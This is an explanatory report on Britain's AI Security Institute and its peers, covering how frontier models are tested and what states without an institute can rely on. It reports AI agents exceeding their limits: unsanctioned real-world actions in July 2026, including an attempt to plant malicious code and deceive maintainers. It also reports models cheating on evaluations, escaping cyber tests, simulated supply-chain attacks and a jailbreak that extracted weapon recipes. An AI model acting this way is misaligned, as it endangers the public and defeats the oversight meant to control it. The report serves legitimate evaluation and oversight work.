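# Government AI Security Institutes and What Countries Without One Can Rely On

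## What government AI testing institutes do and who has one

A government AI security institute, called an AI safety institute in some countries, is a public body that tests advanced AI models and advises ministers on their risks. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models and supply them to the rest of the world. The United Kingdom set up the first institute in November 2023, and more than a dozen governments have followed in some form. Most states have nothing comparable, though their ministries, hospitals and companies use the same models.

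*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave two reasons for government to do this work. Developers were testing their own models without a common standard, and nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge that only governments hold, for instance about weapons.

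### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its protections hold. The simplest kind resembles a school exam. To test a model's knowledge of laboratory chemistry, for example, specialists might write 300 questions with a reference answer for each. A program sends the questions to the model and marks each reply right or wrong. A model that gets 210 right scores 70 per cent, but because the 300 questions are only a sample of the possible questions, the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower. The score means little without a comparison, such as the marks of working chemists on the same questions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described this method in 2024 as a common way to get a quick reading of a model's abilities.

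Marking replies of several paragraphs by hand is slow, so evaluators often use an automated grader, a second AI model that compares each reply with the reference answer or a marking scheme. These graders make mistakes, and in mid-2025 AISI published a statistical framework for measuring their reliability.

The chemistry exam tests capability, meaning what the model can do if it tries. Institutes now run far more demanding capability tests. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster.

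A behaviour test instead examines what a model does without being told to. In September 2026 AISI reported on simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, tampering with software that other people's systems depend on. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account checks meant to stop people from misusing a model, and testers measure them by attacking them. The New York Times watched four AISI experts try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first, but it produced a list of equipment and a recipe after the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

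Different kinds of test results are easy to confuse. A model that scores high on hacking may be tolerable in a product with strong safeguards, but much less so if users can remove them. A model that refuses every bad request can still do damage when left to work alone. AISI's founding paper also raised concerns about broader social effects such as manipulation, bias and harm to democracy, and the institute has since published a study showing that chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

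### How much of a model the testers can see

With black-box access, testers can send a model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access also lets them examine the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, the values it computes while processing a particular input. They can then retrain the model slightly to see what it can do without its refusals, or look for internal signs that it has recognised a test.

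*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving outside assessors information beyond the model itself, including training details, governance records and interviews with staff. It argues that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

Accounts differ on how much the AI Security Institute learns about how companies develop their models. The institute describes "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported in May 2026 that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. The arrangements may vary by company.

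Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before its developer releases it, so the developer can fix faults before they harm anyone. According to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025.

A government needs no such permission for an open-weight model, because anyone with enough computing power can download its trained parameters and run them. It can get white-box access on the day the model comes out. Criminals can get the same access and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven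 months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On that measure, any hacking ability that worries a government in a closed model today will be free to download in about half a year.

### The British institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. The government created a Frontier AI Taskforce that year and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, a change that its director at the time linked to its "clearer, more focused remit". It concentrates on cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, the manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI systems.

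AISI tests and advises. Its founding paper stated that it was not a regulator and would not designate any system as "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. Its legal position had not changed three years later. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain a model for testing and the lack of any power to restrict or halt a deployment. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records an earlier promise to put the institute on a statutory footing, but this has not produced a law.

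The companies cooperate voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls this goodwill uncertain. In September 2026, AISI lost its early access to new American models for 17 days after a request from the White House.

AISI influences both companies and ministers. DSIT reported that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of the 2025–26 financial year, and it tells companies about weaknesses and possible fixes. On 29 November 2026, its two directors wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, warning that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed how uncertain this was. The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a committee of MPs and called for independent experts to check how developers manage risk, according to a transcript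 in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

AISI is large for a research body inside a ministry. It has over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It recruits from AI companies, universities and the intelligence services. Apart from its senior leaders, it pays staff up to £145,000 a year, far less than many of its researchers could earn in industry. Most recently, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October, but did not give the number of years the money has to last, so it cannot be added to the annual budget.

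### The American centre

The United States founded an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 the same body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, officially abbreviated CAISSI, though NIST still lists assessments under CAISI. As Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its word for AI in general. The new name therefore does not indicate how powerful the tested systems are.

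Like AISI, CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's official description gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with priority for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also examines foreign models for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour, and in 2026 it assessed several Chinese open-weight models. CAISI is also to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other countries, a duty relevant to any foreign government considering using its results.

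The US institute is much smaller than Britain's AISI. The New York Times put its 2026 funding at about US$10 million. At the exchange rate the newspaper used, AISI's yearly £66 million is about US$88 million, nearly nine times as much. The comparison understates the total US effort, because the US government has also run a classified testing process since June 2026, but those results are of little use to a health ministry on another continent.

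### Which states have an institute

Lists of institutes differ. CEPA names ten founding members (nine countries and the European Union) of the international network that governments formed in 2024, and adds Germany, Brazil, Israel and China as later arrivals. The New York Times includes India, which CEPA leaves out, but omits Kenya and South Korea. The lists differ partly because a country may join a network, announce an institute and have a working laboratory at different times. Australia, for example, was a founding member in 2024 but did not open its own centre until 2026.

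Taking the lists together gives 14 countries and the EU. For the purpose of deciding what a state can find out for itself, access matters more than the title on the door:

| Group | Members in late 2026 | What they can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Tests unreleased models | United Kingdom, United States | Closed models before and after release, if the developer agrees; open-weight models |
| Has an institute but little known early access | Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | Products on public sale; open-weight models; whatever partners share |
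| Has no institute | About 180 other states, some 25 of which belong to the EU | Published results, and whatever a ministry or university can test for itself |

The division between the first two groups is based on what governments and companies have made public, so members of the second group may have more access than anyone has announced. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release as early as 2024. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. China is hard to place because its institute presumably has easier access to Chinese developers than to American ones.

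Countries in the second group also benefit from their connections. AISI signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 to share research findings, issued a joint statement with Germany in June, and takes part in the network's joint tests. Countries in the third group mostly have to wait for findings to be published.

### What a government without an institute has to decide

Such a government faces three practical questions. The first is whether it may deploy a particular model. A health ministry that wants a chatbot in its hospitals needs to know how the system behaves with local patients, in local languages, when connected to the ministry's own records. A British or American evaluation may cover the underlying model but none of this. AISI does not issue official seals of approval, so somebody in the country has to make the decision and answer for it.

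Even a government that buys no AI has to ask what a model could help attackers do to its country, because attackers choose their own tools. Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Capability tests by the leading institutes are more useful here, since a model that can break into a simulated company network in Britain can probably break into a similar one elsewhere. The damage would depend on local defences, which no foreign institute has examined.

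A country with no institute and no agreement with one may well first learn of a serious fault in an AI model from the newspapers. Britain's AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Developers sometimes come forward voluntarily, and eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes two cases. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a cyber test and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Meta reported a separate escape in August. But British law does not require developers to report such incidents.

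People have proposed four main options for countries without a testing institute. These countries could rely on the leading institutes' results, pool tests with other governments, build small testing teams of their own, or rely on law, purchasing contracts and private auditors. The choice depends largely on three disputed points: whether the tests measure what models can and will do, whether the testers will keep their access and impartiality, and whether one country's results hold for another's languages and systems.

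## How a state institute makes its test results credible

Hardly anyone outside AISI can repeat its most important tests, because the institute often works on unreleased models or on special versions with the safeguards switched off. A foreign health ministry can get neither, so it has to judge the result without repeating the test. It can ask who did the work, what the developer let the testers use, how often they ran the test, whether anyone read what the model did, and how the institute behaves after a mistake.

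AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from October 2024, describes many of the institute's working rules. AISI does not certify systems as safe. It explained in the post that the science was still too young and that testers could offer only a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses.

### Skilled staff and early access

Writing a hard test requires knowing the subject well enough to recognise a good answer, and government departments do not usually employ people with that knowledge of computer hacking or virology. AISI recruited them from AI companies, universities and the intelligence services. In February 2024, three months after its founding, it reported that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and taken on 23 new researchers. Its technical staff has roughly tripled from just over 30 in May 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this recruitment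 among the institute's successes.

People from AI companies know how developers train and prompt their models, so they can often tell whether a low score reflects the model or a badly designed test. People from the security agencies know how real attackers work. AISI can also call on the agencies themselves. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design of AISI's hardest simulated network, and the American security company SpecterOps helped build it.

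An outsider can check some of this expertise through the staff's published research. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by the institute's director at the time, cites a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, published in the journal Science. Other work gives less information about the staff. The web page for AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report on that hardest network, credits a team without naming its members. Hiring from the companies under test may also create conflicts of interest, even when the staff are well qualified.

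Early access gives testers time to work. In 2024, AISI estimated that a light round of automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. A standard round with some expert probing took one to two weeks, and the deepest assessments took several weeks. In April 2026, AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model, The New York Times reported. Going by AISI's 2024 estimates, that would have been hard to do without early access.

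Testing only the version of a model that customers will get is not enough, so AISI also asks developers for a "helpful only" version, which has not learned to refuse harmful requests. It wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to give the model extra training. It also asks for technical discussions with the company's staff, the company's own test results, and guarantees that the company will not log the test questions.

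A foreign reader can compare a report's date with the model's release date and check the report for the exact version AISI tested. It is harder to find out which of AISI's requests the developer granted, because the published reports do not always cover this.

### Effort, repetition and reading

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. AISI rewords the instructions, adjusts the model's settings, trains it further on similar tasks and finds ways around its refusals. It also builds scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools, keep files and work through a long task as an agent. Too little elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless. But testers who tune their prompts on the tasks they later use for scoring will get a result that is too high, so AISI tunes on one set of tasks and tests on another.

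The institute admitted in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker might. A capability score is therefore best read as a minimum. An outsider can usefully check whether the score was still rising when the computing budget ran out, since a larger budget can raise measured capability considerably.

A model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so a single result is weak evidence of its ability. AISI normally runs a cyber task at least five times per model and publishes the number of runs, and some of its charts show the spread between the best and worst run. With the counts, anyone can work out a margin of error. If a model succeeds in three runs out of ten, a standard formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 60 per cent for its true success rate. AISI has also released a free program,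 optstop, that keeps repeating tests where the results are still uncertain and stops where the estimate is already precise.

AISI compares models with people, either experts or beginners depending on the risk, or with other leading models. When an automated grader marks the answers, domain experts write the marking scheme, and AISI checks the grader's scores against those of human experts.

Even a precise score can mislead if nobody checks how the model got it. An agent may reach the right answer by a shortcut, or fail because a tool broke. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Such findings come from transcripts, which record what an agent wrote and did. A long run can use tens of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That is too much for anyone to read, so AISI uses software to search the transcripts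 and experts to read the passages that matter. It has published two of its tools for this, Inspect Scout and Transect. Outsiders see the tools and selected examples, but seldom the full transcripts.

### Published methods and corrections

AISI designs its tests before the model arrives. Staff write down the tasks, the scoring, the comparisons and the kind of claims the report will make, and research directors and outside advisers review the plan. AISI likens this to preregistration, in which scientists fix a plan in advance so that they cannot pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Scientists usually file these plans in a public archive, however. The internal procedure AISI describes should improve the work, but it gives outsiders less to check.

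The institute also keeps part of its methods secret, even from the companies. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them, and some questions about weapons would be dangerous to publish. Other teams can reuse AISI's methods, and AISI gives away much of its testing software, but they still need the developer's permission to repeat a test on a closed model with its safeguards off. This limits how far AISI's evaluations are "reproducible", as Beaumont calls them.

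When an institute publicly corrects some of its results, readers have some reason to believe the ones it leaves unchanged. AISI has publicly revised its cyber test results several times, and these are also the easiest of its results to follow from start to finish.

### Two simulated networks: The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers build as a target. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its early ranges link machines, services and weaknesses into a chain of attack that starts after the intruder has gained access to the network. A range shows more than separate hacking puzzles do, because a real intruder has to use what they learn at one stage in the next.

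The Last Ones is the range mentioned earlier, a 32-step attack on a company network. The model has to explore the network, move through it and take it over completely. AISI records how many steps the model completes and whether it reaches the end. The step count is useful because a model that stalls at step 22 is much closer to being dangerous than one that stalls at step 3, even though both fail to complete the attack.

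Each of the main runs had a budget of 100 million tokens. According to AISI figures reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, one such run costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cost is therefore not much of an obstacle for an institute or a criminal who wants to repeat these tests.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step range The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates the control system of an industrial plant. AISI pointed out that this failure showed little about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck earlier,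 in the ordinary office systems.

AISI also stated the limits of its test. The ranges had no active defenders and little of the defensive software that companies normally use, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so AISI expected better results with more tokens.

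OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and did not finish Cooling Tower. The Decoder reports that on separate expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, a gap within the margin of error. At that point, it was reasonable to think the two models were about equal.

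In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed the Cooling Tower range before. GPT-5.5's figure on The Last Ones was now 3 of 10. The research group Epoch AI later used the two versions to explain why commentators had disagreed about Mythos. Some early scores came from a weaker internal version that was close to GPT-5.5, while the organisations in Anthropic's restricted release received the stronger one.

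Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely. For a model that succeeds 6 times in 10, the same formula gives a true rate between about 31 and 83 per cent, which overlaps heavily with the range for 3 in 10. Luck could explain the newer version's higher score on The Last Ones, but the success on Cooling Tower makes that less likely. For GPT-5.5, the difference between two and three successes is too small to interpret.

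The episode also shows that a result can go out of date without a new product. A ministry that filed the April report under "Mythos" would have underestimated the model that selected companies were already using.

### A harder network: Zero Energy

In April, AISI predicted that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. By July, The Decoder reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were nearly completing the range The Last Ones. AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the results from the hardest one.

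Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. The builders planted a route for the attacker to find in The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy. According to Zorz, the model starts on a machine connected to the network, without a password for any company account, and has to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI counts a run as solved when the model recovers one particular administrator credential, which makes scoring simple and leaves little room for leniency.

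GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model that AISI included for comparison, failed every time. The small number of runs matters much less here, because twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least about 76 per cent under the test's conditions.

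| Reported | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | Not solved | – |
| About 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not solved | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5, updated figure | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Not solved |
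| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

A dash means that the reports on that round of tests gave no result for the model on that range.

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. The headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) presumably uses the time of the fastest run, which makes the model seem three times as fast as it typically was.

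AISI listed many limits, which Zorz summarises. The models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automated protection but no security staff and no human or AI response to an attack in progress. One important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on.

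AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, a step the designers had meant to require. This weakens the claim that the models defeated the network as designed. It matters less for the comparison between models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed and its successors succeeded every time, because Sol probably faced the same faulty router. Real networks contain configuration errors too, so the result may still be a fair guide to what a capable attacker would find.

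Other limits suggest that the results may understate the danger. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' performance. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. So far it has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but it plans to test other companies' models.

An outsider can compare these findings with a private tester's. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also found a sharp rise over GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate in its exercises on finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85 to 100 per cent, though the result for evading detection hardly changed, from 51 to 52 per cent. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with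 AISI's result, probably because the two organisations mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy lacked several defences that a well-run company would have. Irregular also has some connection to AISI, since the two worked together on an earlier study of computing budgets.

Taking its caveats into account, the December report supports the warning that an attacker who obtained such a model without its safeguards could probably break into a small, reasonably well-kept network that nobody was monitoring, for a few hundred dollars. A hospital with a cloud system and security staff on duty overnight would have to find out for itself how far the warning applies.

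### The incident of July 2026

AISI lost control of a cyber evaluation between its spring and December results. In early August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, as newspapers reported.

The evaluation compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models. AISI had given the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do at their best. Both choices were common in the field at the time. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that some actions had limited effects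 outside the test and that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

AISI stressed that the overwhelming majority of the 122 runs went as intended. Of the 10 that did not, nine used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. The other two actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI used Mythos 5 in 43 runs, so the model took such actions in about one in five. That is much more worrying than the overall rate of 10 in 122, which includes models that did nothing wrong. It does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere, because the actions were closely connected and mostly came from one sustained effort.

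The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the machines. They also cut internal access to the most capable models. Over the following days they searched the transcripts of all 122 runs and contacted those affected, including GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place. Muncaster (2026) reported the disclosure on 5 August in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, so AISI went public within eight days of the alert.

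AISI accepted much of the blame. Its general security monitoring caught the problem only afterwards, because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation as it ran. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task by the intended route. This error damages the measurements as well as the containment, since a score means little if the instructions led the model to believe the task had no proper solution.

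Only weeks before, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had searched its own systems for faults. It reported in July that its staff had spent two weeks using frontier models to find configuration errors in a copy of its research platform, and had fixed several. Such a search is meant to find accidental openings, but AISI had left this one open deliberately.

### The pause and the restart

AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. It would restrict internet access and require staff to justify access each time. It would monitor evaluations as they ran so that a person or an automated system could intervene. It would also design tests on the assumption that a capable model might go beyond its instructions, with extra checks that tasks were correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

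On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluations. It described this as the first phase of the work. AISI's value depends on testing new models promptly, so its willingness to pause is some evidence that it took its promises seriously.

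On 23 October, AISI also published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack, with lessons about model behaviour and oversight. The institute had already begun testing for similar conduct in simulation, and those tests produced its September finding about GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether disclosure repaired the damage

The incident gave outsiders reason to question whether AISI would be honest about an embarrassing failure, and whether it was competent to handle dangerous models at all.

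AISI did well on honesty. It published quickly, gave exact counts and named its own mistakes. OpenAI published a separate account of its model's part in the incident, which agrees with AISI's in outline. AISI's report did present events too favourably in places. It described the behaviour as something AISI exists to uncover in a "controlled evaluation", although agents in the test contacted members of the public. But the same report includes the facts that contradict this description, and readers can find them without help.

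It is harder for an institute to restore confidence in its competence by publishing a report. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told Muncaster that detecting an incident after the fact would not be enough, and that developers and users needed real-time oversight from the outset. AISI had lacked such oversight. Its report still called the institute "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", but that judgement would be more credible if it came from someone else.

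The people who work most closely with AISI seem to still trust it. OpenAI provided its newest models for the Zero Energy tests with the cyber safeguards off, and the British government promised the institute more money in October. In the same month, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) announced that the institute would play a key role in the prime minister's plan for principles and standards on secure AI development. This is meaningful evidence, since a developer that feared another accident could have refused to cooperate. But both sides also had their own reasons to continue the arrangement. Ministers had put a great deal of money and prestige into AISI, and companies benefit from having a respected government body test their products.

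The Zero Energy report is a more direct test of whether AISI's practice has changed. Four months after the institute promised better checks on the design of its ranges, a misconfigured router gave the models an unintended route. The consequences were much milder this time, and AISI again reported the fault itself. The institute is still open about its errors, but its quality control still misses some.

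Outsiders could learn more from an independent review. In August AISI said it intended to commission one from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that the two were still discussing its scope. AISI was also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed. By late October neither the review nor the audit results had appeared among the posts on its website.

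## The case for relying on the leading institutes' results

Despite its failures in July 2026, AISI knows far more about the most capable AI models than most governments could find out for themselves. A country without an institute could use what AISI and its American counterpart publish. A model's weights are the same wherever it runs, so once GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into a simulated company network in London, officials in Montevideo would learn little from running a similar test.

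Governments can read AISI's published results for free, but repeating its work would be expensive. Twelve attempts at the Zero Energy test cost only about $2,000 at the median price. Most of the money goes to the people who design the test network, get the best performance from the model and review what it did. If each of the roughly 180 states without an institute copied AISI, together they would need 18,000 technical staff and nearly £12 billion a year. That many specialists probably do not exist. Developers would also have to give 180 governments a version of each model without its safeguards, and someone could steal any of the extra copies or accounts.

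In a mid-2026 article, CEPA argued that governments did not want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments, and that London was for now the best place to get an independent appraisal. It also warned that companies could face a confusing patchwork of tests if every government developed its own standards. That warning deserves some caution, because the article's author was a Google Public Policy Fellow and Google is one of the companies AISI tests. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI and spoke to CEPA for the article, doubted that any single outside evaluator could set standards for the world.

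### How medicines regulators rely on each other

Medicines regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Few countries have the resources to examine every new drug from scratch, and since 1969 the World Health Organization (WHO) has run a certificate scheme that gives importing countries information about a product's quality. In its guidance on good reliance practices, WHO (2021) defines reliance as giving significant weight to another authority's assessment when reaching one's own decision. Recognition goes further, because the regulator accepts the foreign decision itself without further assessment. Recognition usually requires a binding legal basis. Mexico, for example, recognises marketing approvals from certain foreign regulators.

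Suppose a European regulator has approved a malaria drug and Zambia's regulator wants to rely on its work. The Zambian staff read the European assessment report and check that the tablets on offer are the ones the Europeans assessed. They also check whether the conclusions apply in Zambia, where patients may be taking other medicines and pharmacies may store the tablets at higher temperatures. They then make their own decision and are responsible for it if the drug does harm.

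WHO runs a procedure that makes this easier. With the manufacturer's consent, it gives the unredacted reports to participating regulators, who aim to decide within 90 days. Around the end of 2025, WHO counted 41 authorities in the procedure's branch for diagnostic tests. Countries had registered 38 products through that branch, taking 71 days on average.

Rich countries do this too. *Reliance in the real world* (Wälti, 2026) describes a Swiss plan to let medical devices with American authorisation onto the Swiss market. Private assessment bodies would check the devices under Swiss oversight, and Switzerland would not recognise the American decision automatically. Regulators want such arrangements because products are growing more complex while resources are increasingly tight, according to a playbook on reliance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026). AI products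 are also growing more complex, and the resources for assessing them are increasingly tight too.

WHO sets conditions for reliance in its guidance. The relying authority needs the full assessment report, and WHO calls lack of access to complete assessments a major barrier. The authority must always verify that the product is the same one the foreign authority assessed, with the same ingredients, manufacturing process and intended use, and the manufacturer has to confirm this. The relying authority should publish a list of the foreign authorities it relies on and its criteria for choosing them. It keeps responsibility for the decision, so it needs staff who can judge a foreign report in the local context.

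### Whether AI testing meets the same conditions

AISI makes no decision that another country could recognise. It reports what a model did in a test, whereas a drug regulator concludes that a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use. A foreign health ministry that relies on AISI therefore has more left to do than the Zambian regulator, because nobody has yet weighed the model's benefits against its risks for any patients.

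AI testing only partly meets the condition that the relying country can read the full report. AISI's longer technical reports are detailed enough for readers to judge how strong a result is, but they are not complete. WHO solves this by sharing full reports confidentially, but neither AISI nor CAISI seems to offer anything similar to governments in general.

Proving that the product is the same is harder still. A factory can make an identical tablet for twenty years, whereas Mythos Preview changed within about a month of AISI's first report on it. AISI also tests versions without safeguards, which ordinary customers never receive. A ministry could ask its supplier to confirm in writing which version and which safeguards it will get, but in most countries the supplier has no obligation to answer.

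A government also has to decide whom to rely on. WHO assesses medicines regulators against a common benchmark and lists those that pass, but nobody does this for AI institutes. The rule on responsibility carries over easily, because a ministry that relies on AISI can still make its own decision and defend it in public.

The comparison therefore supports reliance much more for judging what attackers could do with a model than for approving its use in a hospital.

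### What the institutes publish

Until late 2025, outsiders had little to rely on because AISI mostly kept its results within government and the AI companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That December, AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which drew on two years of research on more than 30 models. The British government offered the report to decision makers "in the UK and across the world" in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025).

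The report gives a government without testers a good picture of the general direction of AI capabilities. Models completed 9 per cent of the cyber tasks that AISI rates as apprentice-level in late 2023, and about half two years later. On AISI's biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience averaged 38 per cent, and the best models scored up to 60 per cent higher, or about 61 per cent. In simplified settings, models' success rate on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

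The report is much less useful for choosing a product. AISI wrote that it did not intend to compare specific models or developers, and it pooled most of its results. It found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. Protection also varied greatly between providers. The report identifies the stronger model only as Model B, so a health ministry comparing two suppliers could not tell from the report whether either of them made it.

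The report also became outdated quickly. It used AISI's November 2025 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and by May Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the faster trend. The press release had also stated that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, which stopped being true with the incident of July 2026. AISI plans regular editions, but a second does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

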